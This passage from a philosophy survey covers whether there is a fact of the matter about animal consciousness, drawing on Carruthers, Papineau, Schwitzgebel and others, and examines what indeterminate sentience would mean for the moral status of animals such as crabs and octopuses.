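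Brown and Papineau think "free will" has the same history. People once assumed that a free choice was both uncoerced and outside the laws of physics. If physical laws turn out to govern every choice, one can say that nobody has free will or that free will is compatible with those laws. In their view, both are just ways of refining the term. But it remains a real question whether people deserve blame for choices that physical laws govern, and one can ask it without mentioning free will. Brown and Papineau allow that some real questions about consciousness survive too, including two that can be asked without the word "conscious". One is whether our perfect physical duplicates would have to be like us in every way. The other is whether Mary, an imagined scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learns about a new feature of the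 world when she first sees red.

An opponent might argue that if some people had non-physical souls that gave them their mental lives, while others were purely physical, we would say that only the people with souls were conscious. Brown and Papineau reply that the purely physical people would still show every sign of itches and pains, so we would have no reason to deny that they were conscious unless we already read "conscious" as the illusionist does.

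"Witch" is a harder case for Brown and Papineau. If the judges at Salem had become convinced that the accused women had no magical powers, they would surely have stopped calling them witches rather than concluding that witches were ordinary women. Brown and Papineau answer that when a word's meaning could be refined in either of two ways, there can be practical reasons to choose one. They suspect that these reasons favour keeping the word "conscious" and accepting that conscious states are physical.

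Illusionists might say that their claim is about what happens when people introspect, not about the word "conscious". They hold that introspection misrepresents brain states by attributing to them a quality they don't have, which can be stated without using the word. An a posteriori physicalist who thinks that introspection shows us our brain states correctly, but without the details, denies this claim. Their disagreement seems real, and psychologists might one day help to settle it. Brown and Papineau grant that people are strongly inclined to judge their experiences to be non-physical, but reply that an inclination to believe something need not be part of a concept. That answers an argument about the meaning of "conscious", but it doesn't establish whether introspection gets anything wrong. Their diagnosis that the dispute is only about words fits physicalists who already agree with illusionists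 about introspection and still want to say that pain is real.

According to Brown and Papineau, there can still be a fact about whether a cat is conscious. The concept may clearly imply that a creature is conscious if it controls its actions and responds to its surroundings as a cat does, and also meets whatever further requirement the illusionist adds. Cats would then definitely be conscious, because they would count as conscious however we made the word precise.

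This reply proves less than it appears to. If physicalism is true, nothing meets the illusionist's further requirement, so if "conscious" is defined to include that requirement, neither cats nor people are conscious. Brown and Papineau can say only that cats have as strong a claim to consciousness as people do. The gap they have found is in what "conscious" requires of any creature, so it gives no reason to call a woman with a burnt hand conscious but not a cat with a burnt paw. They allow that the concept may also leave open whether shrimps, or even cats, are conscious, but that would be a separate gap and would need its own argument.

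## The claim that for many creatures there is no fact of the matter

Brown and Papineau allowed that our concept of consciousness may leave open whether shrimps are conscious, but they did not argue that it does. Carruthers and Papineau have separately argued that there is no fact of the matter for a wide range of animals. Neither doubts that a woman with a burnt hand is in pain. But they think there might be no fact about whether the shock feels like anything to a hermit crab, so that even someone who knew everything about the crab's nervous system could not find an answer. This goes further than McClelland's agnosticism about machines, which is only the view that nobody can tell what the answer is.

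### Consciousness as broadcasting

Carruthers starts from the global workspace theory, a scientific theory of human consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators later turned it into a theory about neurons. On this theory, the brain's many specialised systems mostly work separately and unconsciously. Sometimes a signal from one system enters the "global workspace", which means that it becomes available to many others at once, including those for reasoning, planning, memory and speech. Being conscious consists in this wide availability. A driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, complain about it and remember it later. A word that flashes past too quickly for her to see consciously may influence her next guess, but she can't talk about it or plan around it. In humans the change seems abrupt. The activity either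 dies out locally or crosses a threshold and spreads across much of the brain.

Mudrik (2025) counts the theory among five prominent ones and finds that the field has not converged on any of them. Michel (2021), reviewing Carruthers's book *Human and Animal Minds*, points out a weakness in the experiments. Researchers usually make a picture invisible by weakening the signal it produces in the brain, so the widespread activity they find when people do see the picture might reflect a stronger signal and better performance rather than consciousness.

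Carruthers adds to the theory the philosophical claim that phenomenal consciousness in humans is nothing more than the broadcast of sensory content. This content is "nonconceptual", like the exact shade of a tomato, which a person can see without having a concept for it. He thinks zombies seem conceivable only because people can think of their own broadcast states through phenomenal concepts, as "this feeling". He used to require that a conscious state be available to higher-order thought, but dropped this requirement because the workspace theory is simpler.

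### The negative argument

In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers reasons roughly as follows:

1. Phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. Any mental state either has it or lacks it.
2. In adult humans, it is just the global broadcast of sensory content, which is all-or-nothing too.
3. Other animals have something like this broadcast, but the resemblance varies by degrees and along many dimensions.
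4. Nothing in our first-person concept of experience says how much resemblance is enough.
5. So there is no fact of the matter about whether these animals are phenomenally conscious, and anyone who draws a line is stipulating it.

Carruthers defends the first premise against the objection that people are sometimes half awake. He replies that being half awake definitely feels like something. Michel explains the point by noting that some of his friends are "kind of bald", but no figure is kind of a triangle. Carruthers thinks consciousness is like being a triangle in this respect. One can be conscious of a dim light, but it is hard to imagine being so dimly conscious that it is not quite true that one is having an experience.

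For the third premise, Carruthers (2017), in *The problem of animal consciousness*, lists some of the ways species differ. Human broadcasts reach systems for speech, awareness of one's own states, long-term memory, lasting emotional reactions, and choosing, rehearsing and inhibiting actions. One animal may have an excellent memory but plan very little, while another plans better but remembers less, so the two can't be placed on a single scale.

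Carruthers does not simply say that a salmon is conscious to a low degree, because someone would have to decide how much each resemblance counts and how little resemblance amounts to none. He also considers drawing a line halfway, so that an animal's state is conscious if it is more like a human's conscious states than like a human's unconscious ones. But humans have many kinds of unconscious process, from habits to the visual control of hand movements, and the line moves depending on which of them we choose. Similarly, a yellowish orange does not count as red if the test is whether it is closer to pure red than to pure yellow, but it does if the test uses blue instead of yellow.

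On this view, someone who knew everything about how a honey bee's mind works would learn nothing more about the bee by hearing that it was conscious, only how the speaker classified it. "Nothing lights up", Carruthers writes. In a comment on the argument, Eric Thomson objected that we should be able to tell from a complete theory which animals have experiences. Carruthers replied that this criticism depends on assuming that experience is something beyond what the theory describes.

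Carruthers accepts that there is also no fact of the matter about whether human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage are conscious, because their systems for using broadcasts differ from those of a healthy adult. Most parents will find this harder to believe than the claim about bees. Carruthers thinks the lack of a fact does not matter, because once we know what a baby can perceive and think, there is nothing more to know about its mind. But it creates a difficulty for his first premise, that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Simon points out in his review of *Human and Animal Minds* that either consciousness in babies is not all-or-nothing, or it is all-or-nothing even though there is no fact about it. If the second is possible, Carruthers's rivals can say the same about the cases that are awkward for their own theories. Simon suggests limiting the premise to beings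 that are definitely conscious, each of whose mental states would then be either definitely conscious or definitely not. This removes the contradiction, but the premise then no longer applies to the bee.

### The neighbourhood and the monkey

Carruthers's second argument, in *The Positive Semantic Argument*, does not depend on consciousness being all-or-nothing. He imagines a woman moving to a new city who visits a neighbourhood and exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" She may be responding to a mixture of things, some of which she could not name. Carruthers says it would be true that a second neighbourhood is also of "this sort" if someone with exactly her dispositions to judge would say so on seeing it.

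According to Carruthers, a monkey has states like *this*, meaning one's own experience, if someone's dispositions to judge, placed in the monkey's mind, would lead it to judge that it had them. The test is easy to apply to other adult humans because they can already think about their own experiences, but a monkey probably can't. To give it those dispositions, we would have to give it the ability to reflect on its own perceptions, and then we would no longer be asking about a monkey's mind as it is. Carruthers concludes that the test gives no answer for monkeys or human infants.

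Simon shows what happens if one applies the test anyway, to a goldfish that has been given whatever it needs to make such judgements. The goldfish would then have something like a human workspace and would correctly judge that it has states like this, so every goldfish would count as conscious, whatever its mind was actually like. Simon adds that one could supply the missing abilities in different ways, which would bring different states into the workspace, so we could not use the test to find out whether the goldfish consciously saw a particular flake of food.

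The test is therefore useless for goldfish, but this may be a reason to doubt the test. The judge in the neighbourhood case can visit without changing the streets, whereas the test imagines an altered monkey. Carruthers also accepts that no single property lies behind the judge's use of "this sort", but he thinks one does lie behind a person's use of "this feeling", namely the broadcast of sensory content. It seems more natural to ask whether the monkey has that property than to ask what an altered monkey would say. The monkey will have it in some respects and to some degree, which leads back to the negative argument.

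### Papineau on whale oil and the octopus

Papineau reaches a similar conclusion in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* without choosing a theory of consciousness. He assumes that pain is some material property. To find out which one, researchers look for a property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they are not. This rules out many candidates, such as brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains. But Papineau argues that several will always remain. If one kind of physical activity in neurons accompanies pain in every human, so does the more abstract pattern of causes and effects that the activity produces.

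Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger" which, like Putnam's robot Oscar, has the same abstract pattern as a human but is made of different materials. When someone pricks it, it feels pain if pain is the pattern, but not if pain is the physical activity. Asking it won't settle the matter, because its organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" in either case. Papineau adds that the problem could arise among humans. Suppose slightly different neurons produced the same pattern in women and men. A woman could then no longer take a man's report of pain at face value, since her own pain might depend on her kind of neuron.

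So far this shows only that nobody could find out, and Papineau agrees that it would be a mistake to infer from this alone that there is nothing to find. His further reason is that the concept of pain refers to what it tracks in humans. In ordinary humans all the remaining candidates occur together, so nothing has ever made the concept refer to one rather than another.

Papineau borrows a comparison from Block about an Arctic people with a word for whale oil. Traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. The word applies to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance from whales. Probably nobody had ever needed to settle which it meant. Someone who knew all about both liquids and still asked whether the new one was *really* whale oil would be asking a question with no factual answer.

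The octopus raises the same problem in a living animal. Birch (2022) describes an experiment in which Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injection site, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injected and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic. An octopus therefore has a state that does much of what pain does in humans. But its nervous system is very different from ours, with most of its neurons in its arms. If "pain" refers to the abstract role, the octopus may well feel pain, but if it refers to something in mammalian brains, the octopus does not.

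Papineau thinks the vagueness is in our word "pain", and in whether the octopus's state is similar enough to human pains for the word to apply, rather than in the octopus's inner life. He writes that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is". He says the same about the word "conscious". A reader might object that if the octopus definitely feels *some* way, it is definitely conscious. To answer this, Papineau would have to word his claim more carefully. He speaks of different "modes of being", including those of slugs and stones. A stone's mode of being is also definite, but nobody infers from this that the stone feels anything. The octopus's physical and functional state is definite, but Papineau thinks our concepts leave open whether that state counts as a feeling.

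### Three ways to sharpen "conscious"

Three conditions illustrate the indeterminacy. Each fits the human evidence and might be what "conscious" requires. The first is sensory activity in the layered cortex of a mammal and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The second is a full human workspace, from which sensory content reaches systems for report and for reflection on one's own experience. The third is only a shared centre, where sensory content becomes available to several systems that work together. Carruthers considers drawing the line at the third condition but rejects the idea.

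| | Mammalian cortex and thalamus | Full human workspace | Shared centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hermit crab | No | No | Probably |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |

On one common account of vague language, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false under every one. If these three are the acceptable ways, "an adult human is conscious" is true and "a thermostat is conscious" is false. Whether the dog is conscious depends on which of the three is used, so there is no fact of the matter. A newborn baby's row would be much the same as the dog's.

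The crab's "Probably" reflects ordinary ignorance. Its trade-offs suggest that it brings together information about shocks, smells and shells in one place, but several simpler circuits might produce the same behaviour, and research could settle which is right. If the crab had no shared centre, all three verdicts would be "No", and it would be false that the crab is conscious. So even someone who accepts this approach has a reason to study the crab.

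Most people will want to reject the second condition because it gives the wrong answer about dogs. They can argue that everyone learned the word "pain" with dogs as well as people among the examples, so a condition that excludes dogs does not fit the word. Wittgenstein's followers would find this argument natural. Carruthers would reply that the question is about a first-person concept, which each of us forms from our own case, so dogs were never among the examples. The answer then depends on which of the two concepts we are using, and people who ask whether a dog feels pain may not have distinguished them.

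The conditions have to fit what people report about themselves. The thermostat meets a much looser condition, such as responding to changes in temperature, but that condition fails this test. A human body responds to temperature in many ways that nobody feels, so the condition would count unconscious processes as conscious. Not everyone accepts the test. Panpsychists, for instance, would not take a person's failure to report an experience as proof that it is absent.

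### A double standard, and a possible common core

One of Birch's two objections to Carruthers in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020) is that Carruthers applies a double standard. Most people find it obvious that consciousness does not come in degrees, and equally obvious that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, but Carruthers treats the first intuition as beyond challenge and gives up the second. Michel agrees, and says that if he had to abandon one, he would abandon the first. Carruthers had said that a theory need not respect people's intuitions about animals because they vary so much. Michel notes that people who disagree about *which* animals are conscious probably all think there is a fact about it.

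This is a good objection to the first premise, but it gives less support to the claim that there is a fact about whether the bee is conscious. Even if consciousness comes in degrees, Carruthers can still ask which of the bee's many similarities to humans determine the degree. A scientist who counted them all equally would be choosing a scale, and another scientist could choose a different one. Some comparisons might hold on every reasonable scale. For instance, a chimpanzee would probably rank above a bee on all of them, although neither would have an exact degree of consciousness.

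Birch also objects that Carruthers dismisses too early the possibility that many animals definitely share a core broadcasting mechanism. Scientists may discover that consciousness depends on this core, not on all the systems that happen to receive broadcasts in humans. In that case, only the third column of the table would be correct. Michel doubts that anyone could identify the core, because doing so requires knowing which features of the workspace are essential to consciousness. That is hard to test in animals without already knowing which of them are conscious. Attention and working memory, which presumably belong to any core, may also come in degrees.

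Even if there is a core, our concept of experience has to refer to it for there to be a fact of the matter. Carruthers says that people intend to pick out a natural kind when they think "gold", but not when they think "this feeling". Simon replies that reference may depend on more than intentions and habits of use. According to reference magnetism, a word or concept tends to refer to the most natural candidate that roughly fits how people use it. The concept of experience might therefore refer to a real division in nature even though nobody intended it to. If we did not know which division this was, we would not know the answer for many creatures, but there would still be a fact of the matter.

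That depends on one candidate standing out. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, compares the situation with the debate over what a species is. Biologists have several definitions, which often but not always group the same organisms together, and each is useful for some research. Chin thinks that scientists who study consciousness may likewise find several overlapping kinds, and that different groups could legitimately stipulate which one they mean. He acknowledges that this sounds strange, and Chalmers has objected that we cannot settle by definition whether a mouse has experiences. But if Chin is right about the number of kinds, reference magnetism does not help much, because several kinds would be about equally good candidates for what the concept refers to.

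Michel also argues that Carruthers's conclusion undermines the evidence for his workspace theory. A bee's brain may contain small-scale broadcasts, and Carruthers says there is no fact about whether these are conscious. But a human brain contains many small-scale broadcasts too, for example in the visual pathway that guides hand movements. If there is no fact about whether those are conscious, researchers cannot make the comparison between conscious and unconscious processes in humans that supports the theory. If they are definitely unconscious, it is unclear why the bee's are any different.

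Carruthers could answer by appealing to his positive argument. A person can judge which of her own states are like *this*, and she makes no such judgement about the processes that guide her hand, so they fall outside her concept. The bee cannot judge its states either way. This answer relies heavily on what people can notice and report, so Block, who thinks that people may experience more than they can report, would not accept it.

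### Two charges of inconsistency

Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, argues that Carruthers's position contradicts itself in two ways. The first objection develops a dilemma of Birch's. Carruthers sometimes writes that a person's intentions determine what her phenomenal concepts refer to. But someone who thinks "this is a pleasant experience" while eating ice cream on the beach intends, if anything, to refer to a felt quality, not to content that her brain is broadcasting. So if intentions determine reference, her concept refers to felt qualities, which Carruthers says do not exist. If intentions don't determine reference, Carruthers loses his reason for denying that the concept refers to a natural kind.

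The first half of this dilemma is weak. The ice-cream eater may refer to a broadcast state without knowing it, just as people used the word "water" to refer to H2O before they knew what water was made of. The second half is more damaging, since it leaves open the possibility that Simon describes. Barcellos recognises that Carruthers also writes of dispositions to judge instead of intentions, but replies that these dispositions may also vary between people and cultures, and that Carruthers has no evidence about what people have in mind when they think about their experiences.

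The second objection is that Carruthers identifies consciousness, which he says is all-or-nothing, with a kind of representation, which comes in degrees. Following the philosopher Michael Tye, Barcellos points to the word "meat", which once meant food in general and gradually came to mean flesh. At some point it was unclear which it represented. He thinks representation in the brain is similar. The ability to represent things evolved by small steps, as wings did, so there must have been animals whose states were neither clearly representations nor clearly not.

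The example of "meat" shows little, since the word definitely represented *something* throughout the change. The comparison with wings is better, but Carruthers can accept it. He already holds that the property consciousness is identical to in humans comes in degrees across species, and that only our concept of consciousness is all-or-nothing. He bases his conclusion on this mismatch between property and concept. Someone who finds the mismatch intolerable might instead infer that consciousness cannot be any such property, and several philosophers have argued this way.

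### Can it be borderline whether anyone is there?

The philosopher Michael Antony uses the term "intuition of sharpness" for the conviction that experience must be either definitely present or definitely absent. A sound can grow fainter and fainter, but anyone who hears it at all is having an experience. There seems to be no stage between hearing it very faintly and not hearing it. By contrast, almost any complex property of a brain will have borderline cases. Antony argues that if consciousness really is as sharp as our concept of it, it cannot be a property of that kind.

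Simon (2017) uses zombies to argue for the same conviction. Normally, a description of a borderline case can show why it is borderline. If we describe how much hair a man has and where, any competent speaker can see why it is unclear whether he is bald. Simon argues that nobody could give such a description of a borderline case of consciousness. Describing the creature's brain and behaviour would not show why the case is borderline, because a zombie could conceivably fit the same description. If the description instead mentions even a faint feeling, the creature definitely has an experience. Simon concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

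Tye, who had long defended physicalist theories of consciousness, takes the argument further. He thinks consciousness is sharp and nearly everything physical above the smallest scale is vague. If so, consciousness could not have begun when brains reached a certain complexity, because there was no precise moment when they did. In a 2021 book he therefore traces consciousness to the intrinsic nature of the smallest physical things, a view that has much in common with panpsychism.

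Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this is the wrong conclusion. In a 2023 paper, he argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates the conscious from the unconscious, or there are borderline cases. The first two are hard to believe. The third requires a sudden jump somewhere in a series of animals, or in the growth of an embryo, even though each stage differs very slightly from the one before. He therefore concludes that there are borderline cases.

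Schwitzgebel also explains why borderline experience seems inconceivable, and the post *Borderline consciousness?* (2023), on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, summarises his explanation. People try to imagine what a borderline case would be like from the inside, but if they succeed, they have imagined a definite experience instead. He also compares borderline experience with imaginary numbers, which most students cannot picture even though mathematicians rely on them.

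This seems a good answer to Antony's intuition. A physicalist can answer Simon in a similar way. She already accepts that a description of the brain does not reveal that anyone is in pain, even though pain is a brain state, so she should not be surprised if it also does not reveal that someone is a borderline case of being in pain. Birch agrees that physicalists should give up the intuition of sharpness, since the structures that scientists connect with consciousness, such as the layered cortex, evolved gradually.

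But borderline cases of this kind need not be common. There might be a few in the evolution of each group of animals, and a few more in the womb or under anaesthetic, while every living adult crab was either clearly conscious or clearly not. Birch calls this indeterminacy "mild". He calls it "radical" when we cannot say whether "conscious" refers to something found only in mammals or to something that fish, insects and octopuses also have. *Borderline consciousness?* reports that Schwitzgebel calls the radical kind "kind indeterminacy". His own argument supports the mild kind, and the radical kind needs an argument like Papineau's. Simon's argument does not rule out the radical kind, because he distinguishes vagueness from other forms of indeterminacy and allows that the concept of a conscious creature may be indeterminate in those other ways.

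### What a dualist rejects

A dualist can accept most of Carruthers's negative argument. She can agree that experience is all-or-nothing, that animals resemble humans by degrees, and that nobody has specified how much resemblance is enough. But she rejects the second premise, that phenomenal consciousness in humans is nothing more than broadcasting. On her view, broadcasting may produce or accompany experience in humans, but experience is something further, so there is a fact about whether the crab has it, however hard that may be to discover. Carruthers agrees that for someone who believes in such properties, the question of which animals have them is substantive. Against Papineau, the dualist rejects his opening assumption that pain is a material property, and therefore also the idea that a concept of pain could refer only to material properties.

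Papineau replies that physical causes are enough to explain every movement of a body. If pain were not physical, it would have no effect on what anyone did or said, and there is no other example in nature of something without effects. A dualist also has to explain how experience is connected with brains. If a law of nature determines which brains have experience, and experience is never borderline, there must be an exact cutoff somewhere in the gradual series of brains that evolution has produced. The cutoff might fall between two shrimps that differ by a single neuron. This is possible, but no biologist knows where to look for such a cutoff.

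Carruthers and Papineau both suspect that people who insist there is an answer are dualists without realising it. In a piece for OUPblog, Carruthers attributes the puzzle about consciousness to an inborn tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies. Papineau thinks the tendency comes from phenomenal concepts, which make every physical description of pain seem to leave out the pain itself. They may be right about many people, but a physicalist can have a better reason to believe there is a fact about whether the crab is sentient. She may expect scientists to find one distinctive kind of process that the crab either has or lacks. This is a prediction about nervous systems, and it could turn out to be wrong.

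## What follows for ethics if the question has no answer

Most people would say we have a reason not to shock a hermit crab if the shock hurts it, and many would see no harm in the shock if the crab feels nothing. On this common view, whether a being counts morally depends on whether it is sentient. Jeremy Bentham gave the view its best-known form in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

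Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, finds three kinds of support for the view that sentience matters morally. A person in pain seems to notice directly that her state is bad. The view also explains other beliefs, such as that surgeons should anaesthetise their patients. And it fits our judgements about pairs of similar cases. It is bad if a patient who is awake but completely paralysed feels unhappy, but nobody worries about this with a patient in a coma. Dung adds that almost all ethicists accept that consciousness matters morally, and that most of the objections come from philosophers of mind.

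Kammerer, one of those objectors, argues in *Ethics without sentience* that people treat sentience as what Carruthers calls a "magic bullet", a single property that separates the creatures that matter most from all the others. They do this without agreeing on what sentience is, much as believers have agreed that they must obey God's will while disagreeing about what God wants. This lets them replace a moral question, such as how to treat crabs, with what looks like a factual one, whether crabs are sentient. If the factual question has no answer, replacing the moral question with it doesn't help them decide how to treat crabs. Kammerer and Dung both use "sentience" in the broad sense, but most of their examples are pains.

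### If there is no fact about who feels

Kammerer has two arguments against the common view. Dung sets out the first roughly like this:

1. For a wide range of animals, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are sentient.
2. If sentience decides which animals matter morally, then there is also no fact about whether these animals matter morally.
3. But it is not true that, for a wide range of animals, there is no fact about whether they matter morally.
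4. So sentience does not decide which animals matter morally.

The first premise is the conclusion Carruthers and Papineau reached about animals unlike us. The second holds if sentience is the only thing that counts morally. Someone who thinks other things count too can say those things settle the moral question about crabs, but then sentience matters much less to ethics than most people suppose.

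The third premise rests on what moral judgements are for. Lawmakers can choose the hour at which drivers must switch on their headlights, and it doesn't matter that they could have chosen a different one. But it would be strange if they could make boiling crabs alive harmless by choosing a narrow definition of "pain". Kammerer admits that this will not persuade everyone, since a person who thinks that morality depends on human attitudes may accept that it has gaps.

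Dung disputes the first premise. Papineau's argument assumes a posteriori physicalism, on which the concept of pain contains too little information about pain for us to choose between an abstract pattern and the brain process behind it. But a physicalist can instead accept a priori physicalism, on which the concept of consciousness works like the concepts of life and memory, and anyone who understood it and knew all the physical facts could work out who is conscious. On this view, the concept comes with many beliefs, such as that a machine that merely looks up each response in a giant table is not conscious. These beliefs might make "conscious" refer to a single natural kind, just as "clear liquid that freezes at 0°C" made "water" refer to H2O.

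*Sentientism still under threat*, a reply by Kammerer (2024), argues that people's shared beliefs about consciousness conflict. Ned Block imagined the people of China each doing the job of one neuron, so that together they reproduced the pattern of activity in a brain. Many readers find it obvious that the nation as a whole would feel nothing, which suggests that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of. But many also find it obvious that a woman would stay conscious if surgeons replaced her neurons one by one with silicon parts that did the same work, which suggests that the pattern is enough.

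Dung thinks it also helps that people ordinarily see consciousness as something a creature definitely has or lacks. Kammerer answers with a story about twins, Elias and Ernest, who never appear together and both introduce themselves as Bob. A man who often meets one or the other is sure that Bob is one definite person, but his certainty doesn't make "Bob" the name of Elias rather than Ernest. Similarly, if two properties fit the word "conscious" equally well, people's belief that it refers to one definite property cannot make it refer to just one.

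Kammerer seems to be right about the beliefs people have now. Neuroscience might one day lead everyone to give up one of the two intuitions about brains, but it is hard to say whether they would have discovered what "conscious" meant all along or changed its meaning.

Dung's more general reason for rejecting a posteriori physicalism is that it conflicts with two claims he thinks we have strong grounds to believe: that consciousness matters morally, and that there is usually a fact about who matters. This argument is fair if the moral claims are more secure than the theory. But Birch (2022), who thinks a posteriori physicalism has very troubling consequences for ethics, warns that these do not make it false. At most, they give us a reason to hope that some other view is true.

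Dung is more convincing when he says that a *few* gaps would do no harm. Suppose a woman ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but has no obligation to give a million. One extra cent can't turn an amount she ought to give into one she need not give, so for some amounts there is probably no fact about whether she ought to give them. Ethics already has borderline cases of this kind. If physicalism is true, every other basis for moral status has them too, since rationality and preferences also came about gradually. So the common view can allow for a few borderline animals, but it is much harder to defend if the gap covers every bird, fish, octopus and crab.

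### If introspection is wrong about experience

Kammerer's second argument would apply even if there were a fact about every animal:

1. People are confident that felt pain matters in a special way mainly because introspection seems to show them that it is bad.
2. If physicalism is true, introspection misrepresents experience, because it makes pain seem simple, non-physical and directly known.
3. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, its verdict on the value of pain deserves much less trust.
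4. So if physicalism is true, people have much less reason than they thought to believe that felt pain matters in a special way.

Pain may still matter, but our belief in its special importance loses its main support, and we have to weigh it against other moral impressions, many of which have turned out to be wrong. Kammerer notes that most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing bad in slavery itself. Even if neuroscientists found one brain process that accompanies every human experience, and that each animal either definitely has or definitely lacks, we would still need a reason to think that this process makes a great moral difference. Introspection made us sure that experience makes such a difference, but it also led us to believe that experience is nothing like a brain process.

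Dung replies that introspection is wrong only about whether experience is physical. People can still tell whether they are in pain or looking at a tomato, and physicalists don't deny it. A judgement such as "whatever this is, it's really bad" is neutral on whether experience is physical, so physicalism gives us no reason to doubt it.

Kammerer has three answers. First, people thought introspection put the badness of pain beyond doubt, and that kind of confidence is easier to lose than a belief that introspection is fairly reliable. Similarly, a single mistake in the Bible undermines the belief that every word is infallible, but not the belief that it contains some accurate history. Second, pain's badness seemed so certain because pain seemed to be known directly, and physicalists say introspection is wrong about this, among other things. Third, the judgement that pain has a special value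 also resembles the mistaken judgements in setting experience apart from everything else in nature.

Dung and Kammerer are partly addressing different claims. Dung defends the view that consciousness sometimes contributes something to value, while Kammerer attacks the stronger view that felt states matter far more than the unfelt states most like them. Kammerer compares this stronger view to sexism. Men have rights, but theirs are no greater than women's, because both have rights as human beings. Felt pain might likewise be bad because of something it shares with certain unfelt states.

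Introspection does seem a poor guide to this stronger claim. A woman who attends to her toothache may learn that it is bad, but not that it is worse than a similar state that nobody feels, because she has never introspected one of those. For that comparison she has to rely on cases such as surgery. We are glad when an anaesthetic works, even if nerves are still signalling damage. But an anaesthetised patient is also not frightened, does not struggle, and does not want the surgeon to stop. So although it is much better to be anaesthetised than awake during surgery, we can't tell from this case how much of the difference is due to the missing feeling and how much to everything else that is missing.

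### Pain without its supposed extra ingredient

Kammerer is an illusionist, meaning that he denies there are felt qualities, but Frankish (2024) does not think illusionism supports Kammerer's conclusion. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, he argues that pain is just as bad if illusionism is true. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", came from the gods, but he did not deny that people had seizures or that seizures were bad for them. Similarly, illusionists offer a different account of what pain is, and that account would be false if nobody were ever in pain.

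Frankish tests this on a case from Kammerer's earlier work. Every night Piotr wakes and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. Then he falls asleep and forgets it completely. Kammerer compares him with a zombie twin in the same physical state. Most people judge that Piotr's nights are worse, which suggests that the badness lies in the feeling.

According to Frankish, people imagine Piotr's pain by recalling the worst pain they have ever had and making it worse. For the twin, they only list a few states, such as a desire for relief and a belief that something is wrong. If illusionism is true, the pain they recalled was itself an enormously complex functional state of the same kind as the twin's, so they have imagined the same state twice, but in much less detail for the twin.

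This explanation relies on illusionism being true, so a realist about consciousness can ignore it. Frankish's other test is harder to dismiss. If the badness lies in the feeling alone, it should remain when we take the reactions away. We then have to imagine that Piotr is in excruciating pain but is relaxed, has his attention free, does not want relief and doesn't even believe he is in pain. Frankish cannot imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the feeling. Pain asymbolia is a real condition that partly resembles this. People with it say that they feel pain but that it does not bother them, and Dung concedes that such pain may not strike them as bad. A realist can reply that these patients lack a second feeling, the unpleasantness that normally comes with the sensation. That is possible, but it is not easy to say what this unpleasantness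 would be without the dislike, the distress and the wish for it to stop.

On Frankish's account, pain is bad because of how it affects us. It seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us anxious and desperate for relief. Many animals have some of these reactions, in different forms and strengths. He would therefore stop asking whether a creature is conscious and instead describe its sensitivities and reactions along many dimensions, placing it in what he calls "consciousness space". The moral question would also change from whether we should care about a crab to how we should care about it.

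Biologists could investigate a creature's position in this space, and there would be no single boundary to argue over. But Frankish accepts that no such research could settle how much weight to give an animal's suffering against our own welfare. If biologists found that the crab reacts strongly to injury but that injury has few lasting effects on its mood, someone would still have to decide how much each finding counts. Kammerer can reply that choosing these weights raises the same difficulty he found in drawing the boundary.

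### Wanting the shock to stop

Carruthers suggests basing ethics on desires instead. According to Kammerer, who finds the idea attractive, Carruthers holds that pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and does not get what it wants. This could be true whether or not the want is conscious.

Kammerer thinks neither of his arguments applies to desire. We define a desire by what it does: roughly, a creature wants something if it has a state that drives it to get that thing. So there can be a fact about whether the crab wants to escape, even if there is none about whether it feels anything. And since we don't need introspection to understand what a desire is, doubts about introspection don't undermine the value of desire. Marian Dawkins also thinks ethics should look to what animals want, but only until scientists understand consciousness better, whereas Kammerer would make the change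 permanent.

Desires are also easier to study. The voltages at which Appel and Elwood's crabs left better and worse shells give some measure of how strongly the crabs were driven to avoid the shock compared with keeping the shell, though they provide little evidence about whether the shocks hurt.

Desires of this kind may be too common. The nematode that crosses a copper barrier to reach food is driven towards one thing and away from another, and on some views even bacteria value what they sense. Kammerer accepts this and replies that desires come in many grades, from a bacterium's to those of a person who wants something to flourish and also wants to go on caring about it, and that more sophisticated desires matter more. He therefore warns against looking for another single criterion to replace sentience. If "desire" covers all these states, there may be a fact about which creatures have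 desires, but we would still need to know which desires are worth taking trouble over.

Birch thinks that when we learn that a creature is motivated by an outcome, or represents it as better than another, we still want to know whether the creature feels any of this. Some experiments suggest that a larger sum of money motivates people more than a smaller one even when they see the amount too briefly to be conscious of it. A computer program that learns by trial and error also represents some outcomes as better than others, but few people think that giving it a low score wrongs it.

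Kammerer's case for desire is that when a creature wants something, that thing starts to matter to it. This is persuasive for a hungry dog, but it is less clear that anything matters to the program. Someone who holds the common view will say that the dog's hunger matters to it because the dog feels hungry. Kammerer can answer that the dog's wants are also far richer than the program's. To find out who is right, we would need a creature with wants as rich as a dog's but no feelings, and if there is no fact about feeling in unfamiliar creatures, we could never be sure we had found one.

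Carruthers wrote that "much can remain unchanged" for people who already think they should protect animals. Kammerer objects that many of them think so because they know from their own experience how bad pain is. Kammerer has called that reason into question, so they would need to find another.

### Four rules for a creature in the gap

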